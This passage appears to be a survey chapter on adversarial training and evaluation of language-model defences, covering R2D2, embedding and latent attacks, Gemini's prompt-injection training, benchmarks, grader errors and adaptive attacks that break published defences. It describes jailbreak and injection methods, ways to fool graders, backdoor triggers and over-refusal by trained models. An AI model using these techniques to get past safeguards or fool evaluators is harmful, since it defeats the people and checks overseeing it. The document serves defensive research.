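Mazeika and colleagues reduced the cost by reusing unfinished attacks, an idea they took from "free" adversarial training for images. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the model's weights to lower the loss on these prompts.
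4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Over 500 updates, each place in the pool gets about 110 GCG steps on average, although each update pays for only five per prompt. If t is the harmful opening that the attack aims for and r is a fixed refusal, the loss is

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + loss on ordinary conversations

The first term trains the model to make the harmful answer less likely, the second trains it to make the refusal more likely, and the third is meant to keep it useful. If an attack raises the probability of t to 0.8, the first term is 1.61, and it falls to 0.11 once training has cut that probability to 0.1.

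Training a 7-billion-weight model with R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave the adversarially trained model 40 harmless requests, and it refused 23 of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It had learned to refuse commands because most of the harmful requests in its training data were phrased that way. This loss of usefulness was less apparent on a test of conversation quality, where the model scored 6.0 and a comparable model scored 6.5.

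Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because they often leave out the chat template, the markers that surround a user's message in normal use. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions.

### Perturbing the token embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that can take any value. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers instead of the text, which makes PGD possible again. If x stands for the embeddings of a harmful request and ŷ for the harmful answer, each step is

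δᵗ⁺¹ = δᵗ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δᵗ))

An ℓ2 budget limits how far each token's embedding can move. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the budget was 5% to 7.5% of the average ℓ2 norm of an embedding. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type.

Their first training method, CAT, uses the same three kinds of term as R2D2, with y as the refusal:

−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) + loss on ordinary conversations

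The middle term has no lower limit, because the model can always make the harmful answer less likely. In early runs this term dominated training and models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues limited how low it could go. They also used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model p₀ without an attack:

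h = log( p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ) − log( p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) )

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer are e² (about 7.4) times those in the original model. Raising the odds further increases the loss, so training does not keep pushing them up.

The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, along with the share of the 40 harmless requests that each model refused:

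| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 35% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 0% |
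| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 57.5% |

The paper's text gives a success rate of 40% instead of 60% for PAIR against R2D2. With only 40 requests, even a success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The last column can also leave out drawbacks of the training. The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused hardly any of the harmless requests, but it refused 217 of the 5,700 exam questions. Conversation quality scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points out of ten for the models in the table.

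One embedding attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for the shortened GCG attack in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2's whole training run took about 700 times as many passes as CAT's and 300 times as many as CAPO's, but they assumed 2,000 updates for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratios to about 177 and 75.

### Perturbing hidden activations

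Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Each layer of a language model reads and adds to a running list of numbers for every token, and the attack perturbs these numbers, the model's hidden activations. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g is the rest, the objective is

min over θ of Σ L( g( f(x) + δ ), y )

Casper and colleagues proposed an untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Their attack picks the δ that most increases the loss on the desired answer y, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance what the model might do wrong. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made it targeted. Their δ minimises the loss on a particular harmful answer ỹ instead:

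δ = the perturbation that minimises L( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The researchers reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract ideas, so perturbing them might trigger the harmful behaviour itself rather than one wording of the request. They attacked four layers spread through the network, each with its own budget, and perturbed only the prompt tokens.

The table gives their attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The second column is for a model trained on refusals without any attack, and the third is for a model whose training also included attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden activations. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, here combined with GCG.

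| Test | Original | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the improvement in every row except PAIR. The table also doesn't show the effects of the hidden-layer attacks and the embedding attacks separately. The drawbacks were small. The training made the model refuse 0.2% of harmless requests and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 2.6 points.

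On the older Llama-2-7B, the model trained with both kinds of internal attack refused 3.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for the original and 6.2% for R2D2. R2D2 did far better here than its 57.5% in Xhonneux and colleagues' test, but the two tests used different models and requests. Training with internal attacks took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, though only about 36 times fewer processor-hours.

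Some of these success rates may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of those the automatic judge had counted as successes were false positives. They also found prompts of their own that still got past the trained Llama-3 model.

Latent attacks also helped against hidden triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues tested them on five models that others had trained to behave harmfully whenever a secret phrase appeared. Without knowledge of the phrase, standard harmlessness training had little effect, but adding latent attacks largely removed the behaviour in all five. This is some of the best evidence for the method, because the perturbations evidently elicited a behaviour that no prompt in the training data triggered.

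However, the training doesn't seem to erase what a model knows. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models to forget hazardous knowledge and then retrained them on two examples of it. This restored 74.7% of the lost performance on average, or 59.9% when the forgetting stage included latent attacks.

### Training against an attacker model

A developer can also use a second language model to write the attacks, and keep training that model as the defender improves. The attacker is trained to maximise the defender's rate of harmful answers, and the defender to minimise it. The attacker's prompts are ordinary text, so the defender trains on the kind of rewording that PAIR uses and GCG never produces.

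Mazeika and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Ge and others that alternates in this way, using automated attacks to produce new prompts four times during training. R2D2 refreshes some of its attacks at every update. Four rounds may be too few, since the Go program described earlier was still vulnerable to newly trained adversaries after nine. An attacker model can also settle on a few phrasings that work, which would leave the defender with a narrow set of examples.

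### Model size, attack compute and training compute

Larger language models are not reliably harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, although the families differed greatly in robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found the same for seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights from five developers. The ranking of those seven models changed with the measure of success, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between them.

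In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied size more systematically, with models from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They mostly turned the models into classifiers, such as spam detectors, because a wrong label is easier to count than a harmful answer. Their attack success rate is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly before the attack but wrongly after it. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. But on spam, a model over 50 times as large as another was easier to fool.

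Adversarial training improved robustness much more than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts using the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% with further rounds. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more.

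This robustness transfers better to attacks that resemble the training attack. Models trained against GCG suffixes also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds suffixes. When the attacker inserted the adversarial string 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the start.

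Howe and colleagues also studied how much more computation an attacker needs when the defender uses more for training. For every model size they tested, doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. If quadrupling the training computation only doubled the attacker's, for example, the defender would at that rate need 100 times as much computation to make the attacker use ten times as much.

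Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender, and the paper suggests that defence could eventually have the advantage if the trend continues, though this is a long extrapolation from small classifiers. The training also used GCG, and replacing it with attacks on embeddings or activations, which take less compute, might already improve the defender's position.

### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

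Google DeepMind has described adversarial training on Gemini, a widely used model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) deals with attackers who hide instructions in material that the model reads for a user. For example, a user might ask Gemini to summarise new emails, one of which tells it to forward private information to the attacker. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a function call that sends the correct information to the attacker.

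To build the training set, they first wrote varied conversations involving different tools and kinds of private data. They then used automated attacks to produce many thousands of injected instructions that worked against the model. Finally, they generated answers in which the model was meant to ignore the injection and do what the user had asked, and removed any in which it obeyed the injection. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers and also used reinforcement learning.

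The next table compares the resulting model, Gemini 2.5, with Gemini 2.0, using attacks optimised against each model. TAP and Actor-Critic search for injections in natural language, while beam search looks for strings of random-looking tokens. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function.

| Function the attacker wants called | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
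| Send email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Send email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Send email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Create calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Create calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Create calendar event | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

In the table, the average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues report this as a reduction of about 47%, which is correct if they mean percentage points. The training stopped nearly all attacks that use random-looking tokens, but it did much less against natural-language attacks and almost nothing against TAP on the calendar function. The two models also differ in ways other than this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 is easier to attack in natural language because it follows instructions better, which would hide part of the training's benefit.

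The new model looked much more robust on a static set of 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0, where attack success fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated its robustness if they had tested only on this set. Even their adaptive tests used the attack algorithms that had produced the training data, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

In the hardest case, TAP attacks on the calendar function, a simple written warning not to reveal private information worked better than adversarial training. The attack success rate was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% for the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5 with it. But Shi and colleagues think the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one function call, and may work less well in more complex ones.

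They also say that adversarial training doesn't have to make a model noticeably worse at other tasks. Their main evidence is that the trained model scored 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers, about the same as other leading models. This rules out serious damage to general quality. But a leaderboard of ordinary chats would probably not show whether the model now ignores legitimate instructions in a user's documents, the closest equivalent of refusing a harmless request.

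### Do internal attacks protect against real text?

It isn't obvious that training on perturbed embeddings should help against jailbreaks. Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1). These are about 1.4 apart, so a perturbation with a budget of 0.05 can't turn "cat" into another word. Training never includes a reworded request or an added suffix, and a real attack moves the embeddings much further than the budget allows.

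Even so, the perturbations clearly reduce GCG's success rate. It fell by 52.5 percentage points on Gemma when Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned with them, but changed by no more than 2.5 points when they ran the same kind of fine-tuning without them. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the result, because embedding attacks with no limit on perturbation size succeeded against every trained model. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and under GCG, but the p-value they report implies only four data points.

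*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why training on perturbed embeddings also helps against attacks on the original input. For a simplified transformer, it proves a bound on the error under such attacks, and the bound gets tighter as training allows larger embedding perturbations. Real language models are far more complicated than the one in the proof.

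The evidence for adversarial training is weaker against attacks that reword the request. CAT left PAIR's success rate at 40% on Phi-3-Mini and only reduced it from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral 7B, while GCG's success rate fell sharply on both models. CAPO and latent training did better against PAIR, but on few models. Nasr and colleagues have since used stronger adaptive attacks to defeat other trained defences, namely Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Until someone tests CAPO and latent training against attacks this strong, the low attack success rates reported for them are best read as results against standard attacks.

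*MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with attacks on the text itself. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), it takes about as long to run as CAT. The same paper cites a 2025 result that training on short suffixes can protect against much longer ones, and that the suffix length a model can withstand grows with the square of the length used in training. If that holds widely, developers could train on short suffixes, which take less compute to find.

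Embedding attacks are also a direct threat to models whose weights are public. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that anyone with the weights can perturb the embeddings directly, and that such attacks are considerably stronger than text attacks. These attackers don't have to stay within a perturbation budget, and every model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained failed against attacks with no budget. Training on internal attacks can therefore offer much more protection to a model that people reach only through text than to one they can download.

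## Testing the defences of language models

Attackers use jailbreaks to get answers that a language model should refuse to give. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. Neither has a natural perturbation budget, so evaluators report attack success rates instead of robust accuracy. These rates depend on the requests, the attacks, the number of attempts and the grader that judges success.

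### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it contains | How it grades success |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, such as help with weapons or phishing emails | A trained classifier reads the answer |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes | A language model decides whether the answer complies |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests that have specific, checkable answers | A language model scores how specific and convincing the answer is; a refusal scores zero |
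| AgentDojo | Tasks for a model that uses tools, with injected instructions | A program checks whether the model did what the attacker wanted |

StrongREJECT's finer scale is useful because a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, which a grader that checks only for refusals would miss. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other.

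Each AgentDojo scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's. The user might want a summary of a chat channel, while the attacker wants a file deleted. A program can check whether the file was deleted more reliably than it can judge free text. AgentDojo also measures utility, the share of users' tasks that the model completes. However, it comes with only a static set of attacks, which Nasr and colleagues say existing defences quickly beat.

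HarmBench sends one message per attempt, but real attackers can continue the conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models both ways, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 was 2.7% with single messages and 24.7% in longer conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 18.1% to 73.3%, but for Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. A ranking based on single messages may therefore be wrong for longer conversations.

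### How grader errors move the score

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags. Together they determine the reported success rate:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier built to judge jailbreaks with three general chat models. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The chat models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

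Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A grader with the classifier's precision and recall flags 487 of these and 96 harmless ones, which gives a measured success rate of 58%. A grader with a recall of 0.06 and a precision of 0.9 gives a rate of 3%. Gao recommends correcting the rate for precision, which lowers the first figure to 49% but leaves the second at 3%. The evaluator also has to divide by the grader's recall to correct for the harmful answers it misses.

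A grader can agree with a better one on most responses and still give a useless attack success rate. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared graders on the same 3,600 model responses, using the same grading instructions. On one set of 900 responses, graders with 8 or 9 billion parameters found that the model had complied in 1.0% of cases, while a stronger grader found 24.8%. On another set, the small graders found no compliance. They still agreed with the best graders on 67% to 83% of responses. If the true compliance rate is about 25%, a grader that never reports compliance can still be right on about three-quarters of responses.

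*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six graders with the majority label of three experts on 100 responses, and argues that avoiding false positives matters more than catching every jailbreak. This is sensible when someone claims that an attack works, but when a developer claims that a defence works, a grader this strict misses some of the defence's failures and makes it look better than it is.

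An attack can also exploit the grader. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving its goal, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. When Gao added harmless framing to harmful answers without changing the harmful text, each chat model grading them reversed its verdict on 57% to 100% of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that some newer attacks may be better at fooling graders but no better at breaking models.

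### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve published defences from four families. Most of the original papers had used static attack sets or weak automated attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

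| Family | Defence | How it is meant to work | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model's internal activations to interrupt harmful answers | 100% |
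| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | As above | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | As above | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | As above | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model fail a hidden task | Bypassed in every case |
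| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the defence added.

Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of access for the attacker: the model's weights, its outputs with probabilities, and its outputs alone. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Against the filters, the automated attacker could also see the detector's confidence score, which many real attackers could not see.

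With Llama-3.3-70B as the main model, automated search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time without details of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details.

The results for trained defences show most clearly that static tests can mislead. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. Circuit Breakers and StruQ also failed. All three defences were trained on adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues compare them to image classifiers trained on stored or weak attacks, which also failed once the attacks changed.

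The main model also affected the results. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack even without an added defence, but automated search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. With the seven add-on defences, the success rate ranged from 47% to 81%, whereas with Gemini it was at least 90% for most of them. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to raise the GPT-5 Mini figures, but they did not test this.

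They also left out systems that decide which tools to use before reading any untrusted material, because injections could not succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit fewer tasks and are less useful, but they are an important exception to the pattern. They protect by restricting what an injection can influence rather than by recognising it.

### People against automated search

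Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for 40 challenges and could see how the model responded. They defeated all 40 without knowing which defence, if any, was in place.

The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario, but at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours people somewhat, because many of them attacked each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

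The success rate per submission is a poor guide to whether a defence helped. With MELON, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people still broke the defence. With PromptGuard, the rate was higher than without a defence on five of six models. PromptGuard probably did not make the models easier to attack, because the participants differed in skill and could submit small variations of an injection that already worked.

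Nasr and colleagues say that their figures should not be used to rank the defences, because they used different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. PIGuard's 71% may mean that it is harder to beat, or only that this search was poorly suited to it.

### How much a defence raises the attacker's cost

A defence that eventually fails can still be useful if it slows attacks or makes them require more resources. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. For image classifiers, extra computing time should not count as robustness, because an attacker with the weights can search for attacks in private. But an attacker who has to send thousands of queries to a hosted language model risks losing the account. That risk matters less for prompt injection, since the attacker may be able to rehearse on a separate account before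 targeting a victim.

The number of queries is the simplest measure of cost. Nasr and colleagues report these figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Added defence | Median queries to first success | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard makes an attack take more than three times as many queries, but it nearly halves the number of tasks the model completes. The median query counts leave out scenarios where the search failed, so they understate how many queries it takes to attack the stronger defences.

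The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, often measures how difficult an attack is by the hours of expert work it takes. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a field. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

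These hours apply only to the requests a developer has worked hardest to block. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's attack team said that less protected requests took about ten minutes. The time varied between developers, from about 30 minutes to five hours. It also depends on the testers' skill and falls once they have tools from earlier work.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, measured the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four models. On each model, it ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks, all based on published techniques (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost for these two above $14,200.

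That last figure is the cost of a search that found no successful attack, so it is not a firm minimum. If each attack had the same small chance of success, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the expected cost of a success is above roughly $4,700. That is still about 80 times the figure for Grok, so the gap between the models is real for these attacks. FAR.AI calls its test a floor, since an attacker with a new technique might pay much less.

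Evaluators can also report the attack success rate after k attempts. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been 99%, so evaluators should measure success after many attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

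### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested one defence on people for longer than most developers test theirs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which adds two classifiers to a language model. One screens the user's prompt and the other screens the answer as the model generates it. Both are trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

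Their 2026 version reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. A probe on the main model's internal activations first scores every exchange at almost no extra cost. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a small language model. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

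On about 7,000 stored attacks, the probe and the small language model made less correlated errors than two language-model classifiers did. Combining the probe with the small model therefore worked better than combining the two classifiers, as expected from the earlier discussion of ensembles.

For each version, people tried to find one jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A language model graded the detail.

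| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computation | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and discovered only one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. No one found a jailbreak that made the system answer all eight questions in enough detail.

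The savings in computation are large and easy to measure. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The language model behind the classifiers also changed between tests, and some tests used different questions and rewards.

Long testing by one group can also miss what others find. Participants in the paid programme found no jailbreak that got the system with two language-model stages to answer all eight questions, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

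### What developers and public institutes report now

Developers publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards now separate prompt-injection results by where the model works, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether extra safeguards are on, which reveals differences that a single average would hide. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of success without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

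The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares models from several developers on a Gray Swan test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes most of these figures, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the one for Opus 4.8:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
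| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

This is a large improvement on the models Nasr and colleagues attacked, though the tests differ too much to say how large. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. Willison (2026) similarly says that 6,000 failed attempts in one case do not rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advises against using these models where an injection could do irreversible damage.

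Claims about jailbreaks are usually harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking as "comparably robust" to those of an earlier model and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and said its safeguards were as robust as before while blocking about 55% fewer requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outsiders can't judge that trade-off without an attack success rate for both versions.

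Claims about a model's robustness can quickly need revising, as the first release of Claude Fable 5 shows. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, the company said more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. By 1 July, a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and Anthropic had added a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The original claim could still be true, because the jailbreak may not have been universal. The 99% figure covers a known technique, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

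According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6.2 that it changed which high-risk requests the models refuse after jailbreak resistance got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, so it trained a language model to attack its other models.

Public institutes also test models independently, but they publish few comparable numbers. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares the problems it finds with developers, who can then fix them, so this figure may soon be out of date.

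### Which figures an outsider can compare

| Figure | What an outsider can compare |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan's success rate within 15 attempts | Models from different developers on the same test |
| FAR.AI's cost of a universal jailbreak | Four models against published techniques |
| AISI's hours to a jailbreak | Broad changes over time, if the testers and requests are similar |
| A developer's own adaptive test | Versions from that developer, if the attack stayed the same |
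| "As robust as before" | Nothing, without the numbers behind it |

Comparisons within one test are the most useful, but the publisher still matters, since Anthropic chose to print a table in which its own models lead. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports attack success rates from Gray Swan's own tracker of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A reader can compare these two rates with each other, but not with the table above unless both tests used the same attacks and number of attempts.

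A developer's before-and-after figures can also combine several changes. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an adaptive test of whether attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning. Attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Because both the model and its safeguards changed, the result doesn't show how much either contributed. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test the new model with the old safeguards as well.
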